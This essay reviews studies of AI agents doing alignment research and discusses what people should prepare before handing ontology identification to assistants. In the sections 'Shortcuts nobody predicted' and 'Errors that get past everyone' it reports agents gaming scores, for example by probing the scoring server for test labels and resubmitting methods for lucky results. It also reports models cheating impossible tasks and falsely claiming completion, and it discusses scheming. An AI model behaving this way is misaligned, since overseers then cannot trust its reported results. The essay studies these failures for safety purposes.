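In the SmartVault, people have to supervise a system that knows more than they do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents had to find a way to train a strong language model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model, or teacher, has about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the strong model, or student, has about four billion. In the main task, the student learns from the teacher's labels, many of which are wrong, to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

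The score is called *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (P_student − P_teacher) / (P_ceiling − P_teacher),

where P is performance on test examples and P_ceiling is what the same student achieves when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

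A student that copied every one of its teacher's mistakes would have a PGR of 0. In the vault example, the teacher corresponds to the person watching the footage, so a human simulator would also score 0. The measure works only because the test set includes correct labels for examples that the teacher gets wrong, which a real vault would lack.

Wen and colleagues call a task *outcome-gradable* if a program can score any attempt at it in this way. They gave this one to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Each agent had its own workspace with software for training models, and the agents exchanged findings and code. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

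Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days (800 hours in total), for about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the two researchers adapted existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set partly became practice material, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

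One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal state, without using any labels, for a direction that might separate right answers from wrong ones. The search can't determine which end of the direction means "right", so the method picks the end that agrees with the teacher on most examples. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the direction and the teacher's label agree. Anyone looking for a direct translator might try something similar. But a direction that followed the teacher's opinion instead of the truth would also pass these steps, and researchers could detect this only by using the correct labels in the test set.

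### Whether the methods work elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new tasks, in which the student judges answers to maths problems or pieces of computer code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relies heavily on the student's guesses before training, and those are much poorer for code.

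Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and uses the student's own guesses to correct the doubtful ones. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. It gained 0.5 points on the production system, which is within the noise. The student's guesses on the production data contained too little information to correct much, and they suspect that they asked the model for its guesses too crudely.

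One trial of one method can't show that the agents' ideas fail at scale, but it is consistent with the results on code, where a method stopped working because the new task lacked something the method depended on. Researchers who find a translation method on a small test system should expect the same problem, because the method may depend on how that system happens to store its concepts.

### Shortcuts nobody predicted

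Some of the agents' methods raised the score without solving the problem. In the maths data, the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. For code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents used the scoring server's replies to work out the labels of individual test examples, and some trained the student from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

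None of the researchers had predicted this, although they had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat at. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

Wen and colleagues set aside harder test questions that differed from the training questions, but this was not enough to catch every shortcut. On maths and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also worked on the harder questions. The researchers recommend testing every method on an entirely new dataset.

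The amount of instruction also mattered. Wen and colleagues pointed each agent in a different but vague direction, such as using tools for looking inside models or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the nine agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR. Agents also performed much worse when they started from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. They did worse with a fixed workflow than with none, because they went straight to full training runs when a small experiment could have shown that an idea rested on a false assumption. These last two findings come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues haven't confirmed them at full scale.

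### Ten failures that benchmarks already measure

Weak-to-strong training is a single problem, and Anthropic describes it as unusually well suited to automation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems that are more practical. Each is a way language models misbehave, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, following instructions hidden in a document, or revealing private information. All ten already had benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or scenarios.

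Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, propose a way to train a small model for about half an hour, and receive scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score measured how far the method moved the model from its untrained result (0) toward a perfect result (1), as a fraction of the distance. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls sharply if a method makes little progress on any one benchmark. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

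Chen and colleagues took several precautions against shortcuts. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate AI read the code for each method before it ran, and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. A method didn't pass if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. Each failure also had an extra benchmark, which the agents didn't know about.

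The agents made progress on all ten failures. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that they closed between 26% of the gap, for agreeing with users, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and says that the methods "largely" preserve the models' other abilities.

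For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours and had previously written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human idea closed 20%, but that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

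Chen and colleagues found that agents did about equally well whether they started from one of the researchers' ideas or chose their own, in 30 searches of each kind. But all the agents had first read the same published research, so they already had plenty of human ideas to work from.

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to hide what they were doing.

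In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and covered only the same ten failures.

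Of the ten failures, deception is the closest to ELK. The benchmarks penalise a model for stating something it knows to be false when it is under pressure. Scoring this requires a way to establish what the model knows, which is the whole difficulty in the vault example. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose failures with existing benchmarks, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. They also cite researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who argue that automated research is dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement lets errors through.

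### Research questions without a score

Most research has no server that returns a score after each attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope without one, using questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers, who had worked on the questions for months, could judge what the agents produced.

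The first question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a budget for experiments to write a paper good enough for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

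Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after tests too small to show whether they worked. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never looked for a better one, although it had 110 hours left. Instead, it argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, because a few signals taken from inside the model had failed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

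The agents also had AI reviewers. One read each draft as a conference referee would and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how good the reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them.

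They found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to tell a better story. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agents caught it each time. Most failures were errors of judgement, such as treating weak evidence as decisive or stopping early with more than half the money unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. The agents weren't given the option to report that they hadn't found an answer, which may have encouraged the negative paper. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say this could have affected the study's design. The researchers repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. This makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or set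 of tools, but newer models may do better.

### Reports from inside OpenAI

OpenAI has much more data, though the company collected it by measuring its own work. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. These were probably the fuzzier tasks, so the success rates may be higher than they would be across all research work.

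OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would be able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that by October agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. At this rate, a list of what agents can't do may be out of date within months. Some of the increase may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents.

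Success rates differed widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. A simulated vault is such an environment, so agents may currently find it harder to build one than to use an existing one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents also struggled with planning experiments and with research judgement, and that work which looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

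OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them. One researcher working on the earlier stages said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

### Which parts of ontology identification have a score

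Ontology identification includes both kinds of task. The table lists six examples and what could determine whether an assistant's attempt at each had succeeded.

| Task | What could determine success | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find a reporter that stays accurate in a simulated vault when the camera is rigged | The simulation's own record of where the diamond is | Weak-to-strong training |
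| Estimate a random network's average output more cheaply than sampling does | A very large sample of its outputs | Weak-to-strong training |
| Stop a model from contradicting an answer that it gives when nobody pressures it | Benchmarks that ask the question both ways | The ten failures |
| Decide whether a model represents a given concept at all | Experts' opinion of how thorough the search was | The two NeurIPS questions |
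| State mechanistic anomaly detection as a precise conjecture | Experts' opinion of whether the conjecture captures the aim | The two NeurIPS questions |
| Decide what counts as one person's wishes in a model that represents only how ideas spread | People's judgement, with no known answer to compare it to | None of these studies |

The simulated vault is the problem closest to what the agents did best. A program could score a reporter on the rigged cases, from 0 for doing no better than a human simulator to 1 for doing as well as a direct translator, which is how PGR works. An assistant could then test hundreds of training methods, including the penalties that Christiano and colleagues could only examine on paper. It would presumably also find any flaw in the simulation that reveals the diamond's location.

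Finding out whether a model represents a concept at all takes judgment as well as engineering. An assistant can train a probe on every part of a network in an afternoon, but if none of the probes finds "diamond", it has to decide what that means. The agent that looked for a detector faced the same decision after six attempts and concluded that there was nothing to find. If a model's concepts are messy, an assistant could easily decide too early that one is missing, and that conclusion would be hard to refute.

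A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is worse than an open-ended one because it has no clear evaluation criteria and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers spotted the bad papers because they had spent months answering the same questions themselves. Nobody has done that work for the concepts of a messy model, so reviewers could easily approve a human simulator.

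## Choosing what to do now and what to leave to assistants

People who want to prepare ontology identification for AI assistants can't do everything beforehand, and they could easily waste much of their effort. They might spend three months on a probe that an assistant would have produced in an afternoon, or put off writing the answer key that every assistant needs to start.

The philosopher Toby Ord considered a similar choice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He asked when people should work on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally final disaster. His main reason for waiting is what he calls *nearsightedness*. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that she chose the wrong part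 of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research is worth less than a tenth as much now as later, partly because later researchers will have better tools.

Other kinds of work are more valuable when people do them early. It helps to find out soon if a whole field is heading the wrong way. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Ord suggests that an early hour of recruiting could well bring in a hundred hours of labour later. Some research also has *serial depth*, meaning it has many stages that must be done in order. He is least sure about this reason, since the business examples he knows of took a couple of years at most.

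Ord's reasons still apply, but his rough figures don't, because he was thinking in decades. He cited a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. If OpenAI comes even close to its 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, new recruits will have little time to make up for the effort of recruiting them, and a hundredfold return on that effort looks out of reach. His remark about better tools matters more now that the tools include agents that do research.

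### Four questions

For work that assistants might take over, these reasons suggest four questions:

- Do assistants need it before they can start?
- Does it take calendar time that more labour can't shorten?
- Must people hold it independently of the assistants?
- Could assistants soon redo it cheaply?

**What assistants need.** Chen and colleagues point out that without benchmarks their agents have nothing to improve against. People chose those benchmarks, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. Chen and colleagues also found that agents given only one benchmark didn't find a method that worked elsewhere. Wen and colleagues concluded from their weak-to-strong experiment that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Both groups picked problems that a program could score, so they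 have shown this only for such problems. On messier problems, people might still run short of good ideas.

**Calendar time.** *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists some things that will stay slow however much thinking AI systems can do. Improving physical security can take months or years, and so can changing an organisation's culture. A safety method that needs a large share of a company's computing power also needs the company's agreement, perhaps when everyone else wants the same computers. For ontology identification, the slow part is more likely to be finding experts who know the answers and waiting until they have time to write them down.

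If an assistant proposes a translation and also writes the answer key that scores it, the two may share a mistake. For example, if the assistant has misunderstood what "in the vault" means, a wrong translation may match a wrong key and get an excellent score. People therefore need some ways of checking the work that didn't come from the assistants, including enough understanding of the problem to notice when an answer makes no sense. Ord's essay doesn't raise this question of independence, because the labour he discusses is human.

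The Apollo post predicts that AI systems as good as top human researchers will overtake almost all of this preparation. Cost is one reason to expect this. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees. The post still favors preparing now, to get a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer.

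The answers can conflict, so it helps to take them in a fixed order:

1. If people must hold the result independently, they should produce it themselves, or at least check it by some means that doesn't depend on the assistants. They should start now if it takes calendar time or if assistants need it at the outset.
2. If people don't need to hold it and assistants could soon produce it cheaply, leave it to the assistants.
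3. If assistants couldn't soon produce it, start now when they need it or when it will take a long time. Otherwise wait.

Independence comes first because making work easier to produce doesn't make up for a lack of independence. An assistant may be able to write a thousand answer keys in a day, but that doesn't help if nobody can tell whether they are right.

### An invented example: a year of tests

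In a hypothetical case, a research group will have assistants for 12 months. Once a test system exists, the assistants can test 20 candidate translations a month. Only the date the test system is ready varies.

| When testing can start | Tests in the 12 months |
|---|---|
| At once, because people built the test system beforehand | 240 |
| After 3 months of building | 180 |
| After 1 week, because assistants build it quickly | About 235 |

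If the test system takes three months to build, building it before assistants take over gains 60 tests, a quarter of the year's total. If assistants can build it in a week, having it ready gains only about five tests, so a person who spent three months building it by hand would have contributed almost nothing to the project, even if the result was excellent.

In this example, early work gains 20 tests for each month it cuts from the assistants' wait. Nearsightedness reduces the gain. If there is a one-in-three chance that the group builds a vault quite unlike the models it later wants to study and has to start again, the expected gain from cutting three months falls from 60 tests to 40.

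The table doesn't account for the quality of the tests. Suppose assistants build the system in a week, but people then need two months to check that the recorded answers are correct. Testing starts after about nine weeks, which leaves time for roughly 195 tests. If people had worked out the correct answers beforehand, most of those two months would be available for testing, and the group would gain up to 40 tests without having built any of the system early. So the part of a test system worth preparing early may be quite small.

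The row that applies changes from month to month. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents still usually failed at tasks that involved building a test environment, so a group that starts today probably shouldn't plan on one week. It should also check again which row applies before committing a person to three months of building.

### Knowing enough to delegate

John Wentworth, who later co-wrote *Natural Latents*, thinks the main obstacle is the person delegating the work. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it's possible in principle. A less scrupulous expert would have drawn something that looked right to the client. Wentworth expects people who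 ask an AI to solve alignment to be in the client's position.

His main example is close to the human simulator. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague with tools for looking inside the model reports that it's only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. The boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. But this prediction doesn't show whether the plan is good, which the boss hadn't considered. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

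Such a client also won't notice that anything has gone wrong, so they can't rely on trying something, seeing what fails and fixing it. Better interfaces would help a little. Wentworth describes an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Sticking a small rubber wheel on the gear lever solved the problem, but the designer who did that already knew which mistake to prevent. Wentworth advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment to become more of an expert in it first, especially in the hard parts, and adds that partial expertise is still useful.

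A reviewer replies below the essay that checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with one, and that Wentworth doesn't engage with this. The reviewer argues that if checking weren't easier, someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. One commenter makes a similar point about office work, where people delegate all the time. Experience so far favours the critics. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying their agents' methods took them far less time than inventing those methods would have, although they expect harder cases if people reward agents only for scores.

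ARC's contest for honest reporters gives some support to both sides. In another discussion, somebody suggested that people could have entered proposals written by ChatGPT, and the judges would have checked them just as they checked human ones. That seems right, because the judges had already spent a long time working out how such proposals fail, and each new entry gave them something specific to attack. A person who had never heard of a human simulator would have approved many of the flawed proposals. Checking a proposal is easier than inventing one once somebody knows what to check for, so people should learn how proposals fail before they hand over the problem, even if they can't solve it themselves.

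### Starting with what experiments can check

If checking limits delegation, people could begin by delegating the research that is easiest to check. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what it predicts, and they can settle many disagreements with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think and argue, as philosophers do, and they often still disagree. He lists the work that introduced eliciting latent knowledge as conceptual.

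Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first and then use it to make the rest easier to evaluate. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reproduce those results with the AI's help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those readers do better. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check.

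His categories depend on the methods available for evaluating a piece of work, so work can move from one category to another. In 2021, people could only argue on paper about whether a training method would produce an honest reporter, but a simulated vault lets them test this by experiment. That is a good reason to build test systems, though somebody still has to argue that the simulation resembles the AI they care about.

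A reader objected in a comment that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work. He had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found two contradictory figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. A researcher who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is complicated. The reader thought one of the experiments wasn't measuring what the experimenters believed. Carlsmith replied that coming up with this explanation does take conceptual thinking, but people could then test it, which is what matters for his categories.

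The reader wasn't satisfied. He wrote that he can usually check a missing idea if an AI points it out, but he can't check an AI's claim that nothing is missing. This objection is hard to dismiss for ontology identification. A thousand correct answers from a probe inside the vault's predictor mean little if nobody has considered that the camera could be tampered with. Once somebody has, the experiment is easy, and an assistant can run it. It therefore makes sense to let assistants do the experiments while people keep asking what each one measures.

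### Errors that get past everyone

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine what happens when nobody thinks of the right question. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next, and people combine the research into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely it is that the next generation isn't scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. To isolate the problem, they assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong.

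Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance to. They have to measure something else, such as its answers on honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and judge how much the results reveal about whether it would cause one. That judgement is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and an agent that learned it from people's approval would also learn their mistakes.

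Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could keep testing, but with a powerful AI, the first sign of an error could be a disaster.

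Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in agents' research to be harder to find than those in human research, for several reasons. Training for human approval removes only the errors people notice. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. One might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents will produce so much research that reviewers will have to hurry. Some of the agents' arguments may also use concepts that people don't have, in which case a person reviewing an assistant's paper on ontology identification would face that same problem in reading it.

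They are especially worried about agents that design their own measures. So far people have chosen the score and agents have tried to raise it. If an agent chooses a flawed score, every later project that uses the score inherits the flaw.

Even research without errors can mislead people who combine it badly. Suppose agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. This would be reassuring if the evidence were independent. But if all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, none of them provides good evidence.

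A calculation with invented numbers for the vault shows how much it can matter whether tests fail independently. Suppose a human simulator has a 10% chance of getting past any one of ten tests. If the tests fail independently, its chance of getting past all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose all ten tests take their answers from people watching the same camera, and there is a 5% chance that somebody has rigged it. If the camera is rigged, the human simulator matches those people's answers on every test. Its chance of getting past all ten is therefore at least 5%, and another hundred tests of the same kind won't reduce it below that.

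In a real project, the shared weakness would be harder to see. Agents may share weights and training data, reviewers may share biases, and papers may share a method. A group of papers can also be linked even when no two of them seem related. People could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but then they would have to trust the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for this kind of work. One is to train them on similar tasks that are easier to check, but people would then need some way to find out whether the skill had carried over. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the pieces would still need judgement, though, and existing schemes don't handle evidence with shared weaknesses when they recombine the pieces.

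Research on either approach needs practice problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources:

- **Tasks that experts can check and non-experts can't.** A non-expert tries to judge an agent's work with whatever help researchers want to test, and an expert's judgement shows whether the help worked.
- **Finished research that the agent hasn't seen.** People already know how the project came out, but the results appeared after the agent's training data ends, so it can't have memorised them.

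The two NeurIPS questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents belong to the second group. Such questions are useful only for a while, because later models may have been trained on the papers once they are public. Researchers can test older models instead, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, but to test the newest ones, somebody has to keep finishing new research and withholding the answers. As for the first source, if an expert can judge the work reliably, it may not be much like a problem that nobody can solve.

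The paper is mostly argument, but it cites some figures from AI companies' own reports. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. These figures cover only behavior that someone noticed, so they don't measure how many errors go unnoticed. To measure that, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. For now, the case for independent checks rests mainly on how bad an unnoticed error could be.

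### Sorting the candidates

The table applies the four questions to six kinds of work. The answers are judgements about late 2026, and the column on cheapness will go out of date first.

| Work | Needed at the start? | Slow whatever the labour? | Must people hold it? | Cheap to redo soon? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statements | Yes | No | Yes | The wording only | Write now |
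| Test systems | Yes | No | The correct answers | Probably, apart from the answers | Prepare the answers and one simple system now |
| Acceptance criteria | Yes | Partly, since people have to agree | Yes | No | Set now |
| Expert labels | For some tasks | Yes | Yes | No | Start collecting now |
| Better probes | No | No | No | Yes | Leave to assistants |
| General theory | Mostly no | Possibly | Enough to judge results | Unclear | Keep some people on it |

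**Problem statements** take little time to write, and a mistake in one affects everything that follows. An assistant can improve the wording, but people have to decide what would count as a wrong translation. They can probably leave out detailed suggestions about how to solve the problem. Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from starting with human experts' ideas, and specific AI-written ideas held back Wen and colleagues' agents. The Apollo post recommends that researchers write many well-defined project proposals for future assistants, which seemed sensible before these results. The results come from problems with a score, so on other problems a good suggestion may still be worth writing down.

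**Test systems** are worth starting now, but not perfecting. Wen and colleagues made correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty could not be used to predict correctness. They also took the programs from several language models, so that no one model's style would dominate. But an agent learned to group the programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. People are unlikely to foresee such workarounds however long they spend on the design. They would do better to build something simple, let assistants attack it, and fix what breaks. The record of where the diamond is has to stay outside the assistants' reach throughout.

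People should set the **acceptance criteria** because of the problems that arise when agents set their own measures. They also have to do this early, because a group that sees a promising translation before agreeing on criteria will be tempted to choose ones that the translation meets. Assistants can still help by looking for bad translations that would pass.

Expert labels are the clearest case for starting now, because they take calendar time to collect and labels from assistants can't replace them as an independent check. Some also lose their value once published, which is a reason to keep part of the collection private. The main risk is that a group might pay experts to label concepts that nobody turns out to need. It can reduce that risk by first asking for a few labels on several subjects.

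**Better probes** can wait. One of Wen and colleagues' agents built an existing probe into one of the best methods in the experiment, without anyone having to prepare an improved version. But if people intend to use a probe as an independent check on the assistants' work, they should choose it themselves and understand it.

**General theory** is the hardest work to assign to either people now or assistants later. ARC wanted to do it early in case there is too little time later. If the theory also has to be developed in many successive stages, a late start would be a serious problem even with thousands of assistants. But Ord's doubts about serial depth apply here too, and nobody knows how soon assistants will be able to do such work well. The safer choice is to work now on theory that helps people judge assistants' results. For example, finding a human simulator that passes a proposed criterion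 is likely to be a better use of a month than proving a theorem about random networks, which may be worth little once assistants can prove similar ones. Without the counterexample, the group would have used the flawed criterion on every translation it received.

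## Writing a problem statement an assistant can work on

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives AI systems 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Each one is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A system can spend up to $300 on a problem, and it succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture. About 3% of attempts succeeded, so the expected cost of a solution is roughly $10,000.

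An assistant can start on such a problem without asking what it means because the people who set it have already made five decisions. The table compares these with the decisions ARC made when it stated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

| Decision | Erdős benchmark | ARC's statement of ELK |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant starts with | A conjecture in Lean | A network design, a measure of its errors and a way to train it |
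| What it must produce | A proof of the conjecture or of its negation | A changed design and training method, so that the model also answers questions |
| What it may use | $300 per problem | About as much computation as the original training |
| How people score the result | A program accepts or rejects the proof | No program can do it, so people argue about counterexamples |
| What doesn't count | Proofs with gaps | Answers that the model knows are worse than another answer |

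The choice of score also limits which problems people can pose. Some earlier benchmarks asked for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that most open problems in mathematics don't fit that form because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Likewise, a simulated vault can't score answers about what somebody wishes.

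### ARC's statement

Christiano and colleagues begin their formal statement with an AI that somebody could train without safeguards. It consists of a network design M, a loss function ℒ that measures how badly M does its task, and a procedure that adjusts M to reduce the loss. In the SmartVault, M would be the predictor and ℒ would measure how far its forecasts are from the real footage.

A solution changes the design and the training to produce a new model, M⁺, which does the original task and then answers a question Q in ordinary language. M⁺ has to meet three requirements:

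1. It takes about as long to run as M.
2. When nobody asks it anything, its loss is about the same as M's.
3. When somebody asks Q, it doesn't give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

A program can check the first two requirements by timing both models and comparing their losses. Without these requirements, an assistant could return a much simpler predictor that is easy to question but forecasts badly, and nobody would want to run a vault with it.

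Nearly all the difficulty is in the third requirement. To show that a method violates it, someone has to describe a case that meets three conditions.

The model must understand the question. It's enough if the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case involving the same words. For example, a model that can predict a conversation about whether a diamond is "still in the room" has what it needs to interpret that phrase correctly.

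The answer must also be unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete and easy to understand, and the case should be a central example, such as a robber who takes the diamond and leaves a fake.

Finally, the model must have information that shows its answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but answers that the event didn't happen. For example, it may use the fact that a convincing fake is on the pedestal to predict that the camera will show a diamond, and then answer that the real diamond is there.

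A human simulator can meet all three conditions in the same case, no matter how simple the question is. This is why Christiano and colleagues could reject so many training methods without first deciding what knowledge is.

### Leaving out the border cases

Suppose the robber grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust on the vault floor. People could disagree about whether the diamond is still in the vault. Christiano and colleagues leave such cases out and work on what they call *narrow elicitation*. They want answers only to questions that already mean something to people, and only in cases where the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened.

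Their reason is practical. All the methods they know of already fail on clear cases, so an argument about dust wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Some border cases also need philosophy more than better training. In one example, people who believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu ask an AI that represents viruses whether there was miasma at a party. The AI should probably say yes if ten guests caught flu from one another, and no if somebody poisoned them all. But the human idea of miasma is too poor for either answer to be clearly right, so nobody should reject a training method over this case.

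They also think clear cases may be enough to keep people safe, because it only becomes difficult to say whether the people on the camera count as alive once something has already gone wrong.

Asking how something came about often avoids a border case. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields. Someone asks it whether a chair is the same one they were sitting on a minute ago. If somebody has replaced the chair piece by piece since then, "the same chair" is debatable, but it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, in a problem statement for the vault, "Has anyone replaced any part of the diamond since noon?" has a clear answer in many cases where "Is it the same diamond?" doesn't.

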